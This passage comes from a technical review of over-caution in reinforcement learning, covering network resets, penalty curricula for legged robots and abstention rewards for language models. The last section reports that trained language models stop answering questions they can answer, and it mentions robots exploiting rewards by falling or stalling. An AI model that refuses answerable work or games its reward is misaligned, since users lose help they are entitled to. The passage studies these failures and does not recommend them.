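Mani and colleagues trained two agents on the island, an ordinary DQN and one whose network they reset during training. The agent with resets failed far more often and did not perform significantly better. The researchers concluded that resets could have catastrophic consequences where safety matters, and recommended giving the agent better information about danger instead.

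### A fresh network with a cautious agent's data

A cautious agent's replay buffer may hold little that is worth relearning after a reset. Suppose an island agent explores for 10,000 steps and then moves back and forth near the start for another 90,000. If it rarely or never reached the goal while exploring, its buffer shows that water is bad and that the cells near the start are harmless. A fresh network trained on this buffer will probably learn to stay near the start, as the old one did.

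The reset does produce some new data. A network with random weights favors arbitrary actions, so the agent may wander away from the start for a while. But it doesn't try to avoid the water, and every fall adds another failure to the buffer.

Changing how the agent samples its buffer can help or hurt. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* keeps old samples from dominating by giving a sample from step i this weight at step t:

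w = max(τ, (1 − ε)^(t − i))

With ε = 0.0001 and τ = 0.1, the weight falls to its minimum of 0.1 after about 23,000 steps. Adding this decay and a growing critic to an agent with resets raised its final score by 53% on a walking humanoid and by 27% on HalfCheetah. But the island agent's only samples from exploration are its oldest, so the decay would cut their share of training from 10% to about 6%. The rest would come from the retreat.

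Storing successes separately would suit a cautious agent better. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes robots that succeed in only 2% to 5% of their early attempts. A second buffer holds only successful attempts and supplies 20% of each training batch, or about 13 samples in 64. If 3% of the main buffer came from successes, a batch drawn only from that buffer would contain about two. The researchers initially fill both buffers with demonstrations, and an agent that has never reached its goal would need demonstrations too.

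There is some direct evidence that resetting an agent's networks cannot make up for poor data-collection conditions. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), a simulated arm performed worse on a reaching task when it was never returned to a starting position. Resetting its networks every 10,000 or 20,000 steps helped at first, but its performance then levelled off below what it achieved when regularly returned to the start.

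### Several agents with staggered resets

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, try to avoid the relapse after a reset by training several agents and resetting only one at a time. Their method, Reset Deep Ensemble (RDE), works as follows:

1. The program creates N agents with the same design but different random starting weights. They share one replay buffer.
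2. At each step, every agent proposes an action for the current state.
3. The critic of the agent that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of all N proposals.
4. The program picks one proposal at random, favouring those with higher estimates, and carries it out.
5. All N agents train on samples from the shared buffer.
6. If each agent is due for a reset every T steps, the program resets one of them every T/N steps, in a fixed order.

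The probability of following agent k's proposal aₖ is a softmax over the estimates:

pₖ = exp(Q̂(s, aₖ)/α) / Σⱼ exp(Q̂(s, aⱼ)/α), where α = max Q̂ / β

Here Q̂ is the longest-trained critic's estimate, the maximum runs over the N proposals, and β sets how strongly the program favours the best one. Kim and colleagues used β = 50 in their main experiments.

Suppose there are three agents and the program has just reset agent A. Agent B has gone longest without a reset, so its critic judges the proposals. The critic estimates 80 for A's action, 100 for B's and 98 for C's. Dividing by α = 100/50 = 2 gives 40, 50 and 49. The program then follows B about 73% of the time, C about 27%, and A about once in 30,000 steps. If it chose evenly, it would follow A, which is still untrained, a third of the time. A gets more control as its proposals improve. When the critic estimates 96 for A's action, the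 program follows A 9% of the time, and at 99 about 31%.

This protection depends on the critic assigning clearly different values to good and bad actions. A value estimate assumes that the usual policy takes over after the action, so one clumsy move may lower it only slightly. If B's critic gave A's action 98 instead of 80, the program would follow A 21% of the time. Raising β to 300 would cut this to about 0.25%. In a test with two agents on a running humanoid, Kim and colleagues found that β = 300 almost eliminated the drops after resets.

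The formula fails when all the estimates are negative, which can happen when the reward includes penalties. α is then negative too, and the softmax gives the worst action the highest probability. With two proposals worth −1 and −2 and β = 50, the exponents are 50 and 100, so the program would almost always choose the proposal worth −2. Dividing by the largest absolute value would fix this, and Kim and colleagues do so in a later formula for costs.

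RDE may also preserve the over-caution it is supposed to remove. If B's critic underrates every route past the water, it will give a low estimate to any such route that a newly reset agent proposes. The softmax will then suppress a useful risk just as it would a dangerous mistake, and the program will almost never take the route. By the time B is reset, the shared buffer will contain even more examples of retreating.

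### Gains without a cost limit

Kim and colleagues compared two-agent RDE with plain resets on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, scaling the scores so that ordinary SAC with one update per step scores 1. With 400,000 updates between each agent's resets, RDE scored 1.20 and plain resets scored 1.02 at one update per step. At four updates per step, they scored 1.25 and 1.21. RDE's advantage was therefore mostly at the low replay ratio, and plain resets did slightly better with two updates per step and more frequent resets. The difference in stability was clearer. On the running humanoid task, the agent with plain resets fell back to its initial performance after each reset, while RDE had no significant drop.

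MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, is closer to the island. The agent gets a reward only for reaching its goal, and in the two lava tasks, touching lava ends the attempt. The table shows average test returns with one update per step.

| Task | DQN | DQN with plain resets | DQN with RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToDoor | 0.544 | 0.659 | 0.944 |
| LavaGap | 0.761 | 0.729 | 0.793 |
| LavaCrossing | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.215 |
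| FourRooms | 0 | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| SimpleCrossing | 0 | 0.013 | 0.159 |

Plain resets helped little on the two lava tasks. RDE did much better on LavaCrossing, though its return of 0.215 was still low. The ensemble did worse without resets, especially on FourRooms, so the resets contributed to RDE's gains. Four agents did better than two, but the computation required rises in proportion to the number of agents. These results show that RDE can help agents find rare rewards, but the lava carried no penalty beyond the lost chance of reaching the goal.

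### The test with a cost limit

Kim and colleagues also tested RDE on three Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. These were PointGoal, CarGoal (the same task with a wheeled robot) and PointButton, where the robot presses a series of buttons. The base algorithm was Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC), which limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead of the average over all episodes. Assuming that costs follow a bell curve, it estimates this as

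CVaR = mean cost + c × standard deviation of cost

where c depends on what share of episodes counts as the worst. In this experiment it was the worst half, which makes c about 0.8. An agent with a mean cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 10 would have a CVaR of 28, so it would break the limit even though its average was within it.

To take account of danger, the researchers changed how RDE chooses among proposals. They computed a second softmax that favours actions with low estimated CVaR, again using the critic that had gone longest without a reset, and mixed the two:

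p_safe = κ p_reward + (1 − κ) p_cost

The mixing weight κ lies between 0 and 1. Because the reward and cost softmaxes are averaged, a proposed action that looks dangerous can still be chosen if its estimated reward is high. If κ were 0.5, an action with a 90% probability under the reward softmax and almost none under the cost softmax would still have about a 45% chance of being chosen.

They trained three versions for two million steps, with five runs each, and reported the results only as curves. WCSAC with plain resets earned slightly higher returns than ordinary WCSAC but had higher training costs, which rose sharply after resets. RDE with two agents earned higher returns than either and had much lower training costs than WCSAC with plain resets. This is good evidence that staggered resets can avoid much of the harm to safety that ordinary resets cause.

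Kim and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence that resets cure excessive caution. They did not show that ordinary WCSAC was too cautious, and they did not run the safe ensemble without resets, so the higher returns might have come from having two agents rather than from resetting them. RDE's main safety gain was also over plain resets, which cause a safety problem that an agent avoids by never resetting.

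### Training the new network before it acts

RDE still lets a newly reset agent act occasionally. *AltNet* prevents this by alternating between two networks. One acts while the other trains on the same experience. At each switch, the trained network takes over and the program resets the one that was acting, which then trains for a full interval before acting again.

In tests with one update per step, RDE's performance dropped sharply after resets, while AltNet's did not. These tests used β = 50 and half as many updates between resets as Kim and colleagues used on the same suite, which may explain why RDE looked less stable. Averaged over training, AltNet's returns were about 6% higher than RDE's and 12% higher than those of plain resets. AltNet's performance fell when the researchers cut the buffer from a million steps to 400,000. They tested it on ordinary control tasks, so its effect on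 safety violations is unknown. A twin that learns only from a cautious agent's experience may also become just as cautious.

Another way to soften a reset is to move weights only part of the way back. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, do this according to how useful each unit seems:

new weights = (1 − r) × old weights + r × fresh random weights

This applies to a unit's incoming weights, while its outgoing weights shrink by the same fraction. Units of average or below-average usefulness get the largest r. Above average, r falls quickly, so a unit 10% more useful than average moves about a third as far, and one 50% more useful barely moves.

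They tested the method on a simulated ant that had to keep running for 400 million steps while the friction of the ground changed every 20 million. A run counted as a collapse if the return fell by at least 8,000 and stayed down for 4 million steps. None of the 15 runs with partial resets collapsed, while every other method collapsed at least once. With a threshold of 4,000, there were still no collapses with partial resets, but ordinary training and the methods that fully reset individual units collapsed in more than 40% of runs.

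This stability would be valuable in a safe agent, but the measure of usefulness could be a problem. McCutcheon and colleagues measure a unit's usefulness by the size of its recent gradients. A unit that detects a rare hazard may get almost no gradient once the agent has learned to avoid that hazard, so the program might wrongly classify the unit as useless and erase it. Including some stored failures when measuring usefulness could reduce this risk.

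### Resetting only part of the agent

An agent with separate networks for reward and cost can relearn which actions earn reward without losing what it has learned about danger. The island agent could not, because its single network combined the goal's reward and the water's penalty in one estimate.

The reward critic is a sensible first part to reset. *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) found that primacy bias affects critics more than policy networks, and that treating the critic affected performance more than treating the policy. But a new critic can damage a good policy by guiding it badly. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore keeps the policy, starts a new critic and trains it briefly on stored data before the agent resumes learning from new experience.

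The closest test in safe reinforcement learning adds noise to the reward critics instead of resetting them. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) adds this noise to the critics' updates to help them escape poor solutions, and estimates costs with a separate network. Its agent had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with competitive returns. The algorithm also changes how it estimates and limits costs, so the results may not be due to the noise.

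Mani and colleagues' transfer experiment gives more direct support for keeping a safety model. The agent given a ready-made steps-to-cost model also met its cost limit sooner than plain CPO. When the model continued to train on the new task, the agent still met the limit sooner than one that learned its own model from scratch, and performed about as well in the end. A reset would leave the hazards unchanged, so an old model should be even more useful. But if the old model exaggerates danger, keeping it would also preserve the over-caution.

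### Resetting behind a safety filter

A safety filter avoids much of this problem by checking each proposed action and replacing it if it is unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a perfect filter, training stays safe whatever policies the learning algorithm produces, including a policy with fresh random weights. It also proves that the best policy behind the filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy without one, because a perfect filter changes only actions that would make a later failure possible. In the paper's Safety Gymnasium experiments, filtered agents had no safety violations during training and earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones.

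On the island, the filter would only have to block moves into the water. The agent could then reset as often as necessary without falling in, and would never receive the early penalties that might make it too cautious. A robot hand is harder to protect. If every way of turning the pen carries some chance of dropping it, a filter can guarantee safety only by preventing the task. A filter that blocks too much would also make the agent's behavior too cautious, and resetting the policy could not fix that.

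Designers usually have to train the filter too. *FAITH* (2026) trains it separately from the policy and keeps old failures and near-failures in the replay buffer, so that the filter does not forget dangers the current policy avoids. Designers could therefore reset the policy and keep the filter, though a learned filter lacks the guarantee of a perfect one.

### What to reset and what to watch

Designers should start by finding out which component is at fault. If the reward critic cannot learn from good data, they can replace it and keep the cost critic, the filter and the buffer. If the cost critic overestimates danger, they should retrain a copy on a balanced mix of failures and safe experience, and keep using the old one until the copy predicts known hazards correctly. If the buffer contains no successes, the agent needs demonstrations or safe exploration before a reset is likely to help.

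They should also decide beforehand how many extra failures they will accept from a reset. If a reset causes 30 extra failures that each do 50 points of damage, and then raises the return by 2 points per attempt, it takes 750 attempts to make up the 1,500 points lost.

Belouadah and colleagues propose measuring how long an agent takes to become safe again, how much reward it keeps during recovery and how often it breaks the limit. These averages can miss dangers that the agent rarely meets. *SafeAdapt* (2026) therefore also measures the share of safety-critical states in which a policy chooses only safe actions. After agents adapted to a new task with ordinary updates, this share fell in both test worlds, but the share of fully safe attempts fell in only one. Designers could run the same check on a list of known hazards before letting a reset agent act.

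To see whether the over-caution has returned, practitioners should track how much of the cost limit the agent uses and how many different states it visits. If the agent's return stays low and it keeps retreating to the same few states, another reset would probably just repeat the failures.

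## Walking robots that learn to stand still

A reset is meant to undo caution that an agent has already learned, but designers of walking robots usually try to prevent that caution by keeping penalties light until the robot can walk. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. ANYmal learned in simulation to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate.

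Training also penalized the simulated robot for using torque, moving its joints fast and letting its feet slip. Designers add such penalties because a violent or wasteful gait may work in simulation but fail on a real machine. The robot moved unnaturally when the penalties on torque and joint speed were low, and stood still when they were high. Hwangbo and colleagues explain that standing is a good local minimum of the training objective. Any small change to the policy makes the result worse, although a very different policy would do better.

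The robot could end up standing still without ever having a bad fall. Its policy sets target positions for the joints, and an untrained policy of this kind already holds the robot upright. Training therefore began with the robot standing, and its first attempts to step brought penalties and little progress. The only steps it could take at that point were worse than standing, and it had no experience of a good gait, so it could stay still without the kind of misjudgment the island agent may have made.

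### When a clumsy gait beats standing

A small example shows how the weight on the penalties, k, decides the outcome. Suppose a robot's total is its reward minus k times its penalties. Standing still earns a reward of 0.2, because some commands are so slow that a motionless robot nearly obeys them. A clumsy first gait earns 0.5 with penalties of 0.8, and a mature gait earns 0.9 with penalties of 0.3.

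| Behaviour | Reward | Penalties | Total at k = 1 | Total at k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clumsy gait | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.26 |
| Mature gait | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.81 |

At full weight, mature walking scores higher than both standing and the clumsy gait. But a robot that improves in small steps has to pass through the clumsy gait, which scores 0.5 less than standing. The clumsy gait scores higher than standing only if 0.5 − 0.8k is more than 0.2, which means the weight k must be below 0.375.

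Hwangbo and colleagues multiply the penalties by a curriculum factor, k_c, which starts at k₀ = 0.3. After each training iteration they update it:

k_c ← k_c^k_d, with k_d = 0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 moves it slightly closer to 1. The factor passes 0.375 after about 68 iterations, 0.5 after 184 and 0.9 after 811. In the example, the robot therefore has about 68 iterations before its clumsy gait is once again worse than standing. By then, it needs only a somewhat better gait, not a mature one. A gait halfway between clumsy and mature, with a reward of 0.7 and penalties of 0.55, beats standing until k_c reaches 0.91, after about 840 iterations.

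The factor scales the penalties for torque, joint speed, foot slip, low foot clearance, body tilt and abrupt changes in torque. It does not scale the terms for the main objective, which for walking are the errors in the body's speed and turning rate. Hwangbo and colleagues also trained ANYmal to get up after a fall, and there the only unscaled term is the body's orientation.

The researchers also had to keep the robot from learning to fall on purpose. An untrained robot follows its commands badly, and if the penalty grows with the size of the error, each further second can add a large penalty. A fall ends the episode for a fixed penalty of 1, so falling may lower the total penalty. They therefore used an error measure with an upper bound, which makes falling less attractive.

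With the finished policy, the real ANYmal robot reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. But Hwangbo and colleagues published no comparison run without the curriculum, so their paper does not show how long a robot trained under full penalties from the start would have kept standing still.

### Comparisons with constant penalties

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made that comparison on a smaller robot. They saw agents ignore the commanded speed and stand still because this satisfied several penalties at once. Their factor starts at 0 and rises in a straight line to 1:

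total reward = r_vel − k_c × r_pen

where r_pen is the sum of the penalties and r_vel rewards the robot for following the command. The second term also shows why standing is tempting. It is proportional to exp(−‖error‖²), so a motionless robot gets 78% of the maximum when the command is to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second. Averaged over the full range of commands used in training, it would get about 32%.

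Robots trained with the curriculum learned faster, reached a higher final reward and differed little from run to run. The others kept their penalties low but followed commands poorly. Both versions ended with the same reward function, so the curriculum robots showed that a better policy existed under it. The others had not found one by the end of training, after about 300 million steps. This is some of the better evidence for lock-in in a walking robot, though it comes from three runs per version, and a robot that follows commands poorly is not necessarily standing still.

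The penalties seem to have been only part of the problem. Robots trained with the main version's penalty schedule, but on rough ground from the start, also kept their penalties low and followed commands poorly. The main version trained on flat ground until the last 1,000 of its 10,000 iterations. Aractingi and colleagues describe the other comparison runs only as having no curriculum, so those may have faced rough ground early too. If they did, the penalties do not explain all of the difference.

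Most of these penalties concern how the robot moves. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues varied the penalty for failure itself. They used Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot crosses ground with pits and other obstacles. The robot earns reward for moving forward and pays penalties for falling, effort and unsteady head movement. A robot acting at random is much more likely to fall than to walk.

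Their agent learns a separate value estimate, Qᵢ, for each part of the reward and adds them up with weights wᵢ. This allows them to measure the influence of each part on the agent's choices:

influence of part i = λ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖ = λwᵢ‖∇Qᵢ‖

Q₋ᵢ is the total without part i, λ is a constant, and the gradients measure how each estimate changes with the action. A part with a large but flat estimate therefore has little influence, because the agent gets nearly the same amount whatever it does. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward. The agent's estimates of forward reward were close to zero, so it moved little and expected to move little. As it learned to walk, the forward reward became dominant.

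MacGlashan and colleagues then compared a constant falling penalty weight of 1 with a weight that rose from 0.01 to 1 during training. Agents with the rising weight moved forward significantly more over the first 200,000 gradient steps. The result is based on ten trials, with 95% bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the trials. The paper plots the result but doesn't give a number for the size of the difference.

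How much this says about early penalties depends on how quickly the weight rose, and the paper is inconsistent about that. Its formula, after a warm-up of 100 steps, is

w = tanh(0.0004 × (t − 100))

where t counts gradient steps. This reaches 0.9 after about 3,800 steps, but the text describes a weight that came close to 1 only after a million. If the formula is right, both groups faced nearly the same penalty for 98% of the measured period, and a brief difference at the start had a lasting effect. If the text is right, the penalty was probably lighter for much of the period, and the robots may have moved more simply because falling was still cheap.

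A constant penalty delayed the robot in learning to walk, but its caution was not permanent. MacGlashan and colleagues note that their agent eventually learns good policies on this task without any special schedule.

### Raising penalties after success

A fixed schedule raises the penalties whether or not the robot has improved. A designer can instead tie them to the robot's performance, which is useful when one schedule has to suit many robots. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes training separate policies for about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. One coefficient, which starts at 0 and can rise to 1, multiplies every penalty and also controls how much the simulator varies properties such as friction and motor strength.

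After each episode, the program raises the coefficient by 0.01 if the robot stayed on its feet and its average speed error was below 0.4 metres per second. Otherwise it lowers the coefficient by 0.01. So reaching full weight takes at least 100 successful episodes, and the coefficient rises on average only while the robot succeeds more than half the time. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, rises when the agent does badly. According to the paper, the gradual increase makes training less sensitive to the exact size of each penalty, so the designers could use nearly the same settings for every robot.

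A robot that stands still has a speed error equal to the commanded speed, so it passes the success test whenever the command is slower than 0.4 metres per second. If most commands were that slow, the penalties could rise to full weight before the robot had learned to walk. Conversely, a robot that never succeeds in more than half its episodes would keep its reduced penalties until the end of training.

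*GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that should be harder to pass by standing still. Its ANYmal robot learns to place its feet on a sequence of target points. The penalty for a wrong contact starts at 0 and grows with the difficulty level. The level goes up when the robot completes at least ten stages of the sequence in an episode and down when it completes fewer than five. It stays the same between five and nine, which should keep it from constantly going up and down.

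The program also ends the episode if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds. The robot earns reward for staying alive and for keeping its body at the right height, so without the cut-off it could collect both rewards by standing still until the end of the episode.

### Paying for progress

Designers can also change what the robot gets paid for. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, replaced speed commands with a target position between 1 and 5 metres away. Episodes last six seconds, and the robot receives its main reward only in the last one:

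r = 1 / (1 + distance²)

Until then, the robot can slow down, stop or take a detour without losing any of this reward. Rudin and colleagues argue that the penalties no longer compete with the task, since the robot can reduce them in any way that still lets it arrive on time.

This is true of a robot that already knows how to reach its target. A robot that cannot walk yet still has to choose between moving, which incurs penalties, and staying put, which would earn about 15% of the maximum reward on average. Robots therefore still needed help at the start, even with the new reward. Rudin and colleagues added a bonus for moving towards the target and removed it once the main reward had reached half its maximum, which the robot could not achieve by standing still.

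The training also needed a penalty for waiting. Because the agent discounted later rewards and penalties, it gained by postponing the penalties for walking, so it learned to wait until the last moment and then run. The new penalty applies whenever the robot is more than half a metre from its target and moving slower than 0.1 metres per second.

The table shows the hardest terrain that robots could cross in 95% of attempts under three kinds of reward, all with the same penalties.

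| Terrain | Matching a commanded speed | Being near the target at every moment | Being near the target at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (step height) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.2 m |
| Pit (depth) | 0.1 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

Something other than excessive caution could also explain these differences. A robot has to change speed to jump a gap or climb out of a pit, so a command to keep a constant speed describes the task poorly. The final-position reward also made training less stable. The robot receives it late, and only if it has not crashed, so the return is hard to predict. Some runs failed just because they started from a different random seed.

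The problem still appeared in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a humanoid robot 90 cm tall to walk, climb and vault over obstacles. On the hardest walking terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. They never overcame this tendency when rewarded only for matching the commanded speed. The training could not use a reward for reaching a fixed position because the robot had no odometry, or running estimate of where it was.

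Chen and colleagues instead added a velocity-slack bonus, which the robot receives whenever its forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The ordinary reward falls off steeply with the error e:

exp(−e²/σ²)

Suppose the command is 1 metre per second and σ is, for illustration, 0.5. With the paper's weight of 2 on this term, a robot that stands still earns 0.04 and one that creeps forward at 0.4 metres per second earns 0.47. The bonus adds 1.5, which raises the creeping robot's reward to 1.97 and makes moving slowly over an obstacle much better than stopping in front of it.

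They report that the bonus overcame the halting, and the finished policy crossed both stepping stones and a balance beam in 99.9% of simulated trials. But they did not test the bonus separately, and part of the gain may have come from making the terrain harder only as the robot improved.

In a later stage of training, the robot had to learn when to switch from walking to climbing or vaulting. The main reward came only on the far side of an obstacle, so a robot that had never crossed one had no evidence that the reward existed. Chen and colleagues therefore started some episodes beyond the obstacle, where the robot collected the reward immediately. In tests of these switches, the policy succeeded 98% of the time, while one that had skipped this stage succeeded 33% of the time and often walked into the obstacle or stepped in place.

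### What a light start costs

A robot that is penalized only lightly for falling or for rough movement will probably fall more often at first. None of these experiments measured how many extra falls result from starting with small penalties. MacGlashan and colleagues came closest because they varied the falling penalty directly, but they reported forward progress instead of falls.

The robot may also learn bad habits. When Aractingi and colleagues removed every penalty except the loss of reward for poor tracking, their robot followed its commands very well but did not avoid the behavior the penalties were meant to prevent. Their annealed robots did incur smaller penalties later, so a rough early gait need not last. But if the penalties came very late, a robot might already have settled into a gait that small changes could not improve, which would be another local minimum. Starting the penalty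 multiplier at 0.3 instead of 0, as Hwangbo and colleagues did, discourages the roughest movements from the beginning.

The schedule needs tuning. Hwangbo and colleagues say that k₀ should be low enough to keep the robot from standing still, which a designer can check by watching the first hundred iterations. The rate k_d is harder to choose, because the factor should be close to 1 at the end of training and nobody knows in advance how long training will take. Aractingi and colleagues needed a second, slower schedule for the random noise they added to the simulation.

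No schedule can correct a final penalty that is too heavy. In a fast simulated run, the Solo12 policy used 17.7 watts with no power penalty and had a speed error of 7.9%. With a penalty weight of 10, it used 7.7 watts, but the error rose to 19.8%. Some of that lost accuracy may be optimal under the reward, and a gentler start would not recover it.

Early falls damage no hardware here because they happen in simulation, where a fallen robot goes back to its starting position. Hwangbo and colleagues' simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and ANYmal's walking policy took four hours to train on an ordinary computer. The 1,000 robots in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* needed more than 2 trillion steps. At 50 steps per second, that is over 1,200 years of walking and falling, which 160 graphics processors simulated in about five days.

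A policy trained in simulation also doesn't have to control a real robot until its penalties are at or near full weight. If a robot learned on real hardware, its motors and joints would have to withstand the early period, when violent movements are penalized least.

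## Language models that learn to stop answering

A language model can avoid most penalties by answering "I don't know", just as a walking robot can by standing still. Designers sometimes want this answer, because models often state falsehoods with confidence, a failure known as hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucination persists partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine worked this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

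Their remedy is familiar from school exams. A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering scores on average

q − λ(1 − q)

which is above zero only when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who studied in 1970 when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 4 it needs 80%, and with λ = 9 it needs 90%.

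Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule for tests, with the threshold stated in the instructions. But instructions alone had little effect on 11 leading models of 2025. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told the models they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and the models still typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. Several groups have therefore used the rule as the reward in reinforcement learning.

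A perfectly rational answerer given this reward would abstain exactly when it should. But training changes a model in small steps, and a step that discourages one answer can also discourage others.

### One push on two kinds of question

Suppose λ = 4, and the model gets 95% of the easy half of its training questions right and 20% of the hard half. An answer to an easy question scores 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 on average, and an answer to a hard one scores 0.2 − 4 × 0.8 = −3. Across all questions, answering everything therefore averages −1.125, answering nothing scores 0, and answering only the easy questions averages 0.375.

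Suppose training can only raise or lower the model's overall tendency to answer. Because answering loses 1.125 points on average, each update lowers that tendency until the model stops answering in both groups. Its average reward rises from −1.125 to 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

Real models can tell questions apart to some extent. Let s be how strongly an update on a hard question also changes the tendency to answer easy ones, with s = 1 meaning that it changes both equally. While the model answers both groups equally often, the net push toward answering easy questions is proportional to 0.75 − 3s, so the model becomes less likely to answer them whenever s is above 0.25. The effect of the hard questions fades as the model stops answering them. The tendency to answer easy questions can then recover, provided the model still answers them often enough to collect the reward.

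The outcome also depends on the penalty λ. With λ = 1, answering an easy question scores 0.9 on average and answering a hard one scores −0.6, so a fully shared push leads the model to answer everything. The push turns negative once λ passes 1.35, the ratio of right to wrong answers (0.575/0.425), but the easy questions are worth answering until λ reaches 19. Between those values, a fully shared push leads the model to stop answering altogether, although the best policy is to answer only the easy half of the questions.

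### Why the anchor loses its pull

The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, weighted by β, should act as an anchor. It measures the drift by a quantity called the KL divergence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* shows why it fails here. Let p be the model's probability of answering, v the log-odds of answering and v₀ the log-odds at the start. The combined gradient for one question is

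p(1 − p) [ (1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀) ]

The first two terms in the bracket together give the average score of an answer, and the last is the anchor's pull. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), the same factor that slowed the softmax learner with two options, so the anchor and the reward both have less effect as answers become rare.

In the two-group example with a fully shared tendency, the forces balance at v = v₀ − 1.125/β. If the model starts by answering 88% of the time and β is 0.05, at the upper end of the usual range, this means one answer in about 800 million questions. The total penalty for drifting is also limited, since even complete silence incurs a KL penalty of only 0.05 × 2.12, or about 0.11. Silence also raises the reward by 0.99 points, so a silent model scores well above the starting one on the training objective.

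Standard training of language models measures the KL divergence in the direction whose pull vanishes when answers become rare. Measuring it in the opposite direction would help because the pull would remain. In the same example, this would keep the answer rate at about 4%, which is still far too low but would leave the model with evidence to learn from.

An alternative is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several options. Its gradient is −v × p(1 − p), times the weight of the bonus, so it also contains the shrinking factor p(1 − p). With a weight of 0.05 and no KL anchor, the policy in the example balances at about one answer in six billion.

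Falling entropy is a wider problem in language-model training. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy drops sharply early in training and that performance levels off as entropy nears zero. This is a form of exploration collapse, but it need not produce caution, because a model can become as certain of its answers as of its refusals. A model can also stop answering without its entropy falling, so developers who monitor only entropy could miss the change.

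The collapse in the mathematical analysis requires three conditions at once:

1. Answering everything loses points on average.
2. The questions share an internal signal of limited range, so training cannot adjust the tendency to answer each one separately.
3. Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the class of models analysed. For instance, if each question had its own log-odds, the easy questions in the example would settle at v₀ + 0.75/0.05, or 15 above their starting point, and the model would almost always answer them.

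### Silence on questions the model can answer

The same paper tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on short factual questions with λ = 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%. Four fifths of the questions were hard (15% to 35% of answers were right), and the rest were easy (at least 90% were right). The model had to begin each response with one of two fixed tokens, one to answer and one to refuse, so the researchers could read off its exact probability of answering.

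The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right, so it had lost the tendency to answer but kept the knowledge.

A control run for each seed omitted the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor. In these runs, the median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was 0, compared with 108 in the control at the same step. The anchor's gradient in the collapsed runs was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

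This comes close to demonstrating lock-in. The model could have gained points by answering the easy questions, but it still didn't after almost 8,000 more steps. The control removed the hard questions' penalties throughout training, not just at the start. However, the collapsed model hardly answered anything after step 10, so it must have received few penalties after that. A more direct test would remove the hard questions at step 10 and check whether the model starts answering again. The theory predicts a slow recovery, because the gradient would favor answering but still be tiny.

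A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model did escape. Before training, the model already declined about half of the questions it could answer when given the option to refuse. Its median probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It began answering again somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and the median ended at 1.0. The mean was only 0.65, so the model still refused many easy questions. The control for this run reached a median of 0.93 within ten steps. The run still counts as lock-in because the model learned to refuse within ten steps and took more than 6,000 to start answering again, but one run is not enough to establish how typical the escape is.

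The researchers chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points. They also made the model choose whether to answer before doing any reasoning, and they did not test refusals in ordinary language. These choices made the mechanism easy to measure, but probably also made a collapse more likely.

### Penalties that produced useful abstention

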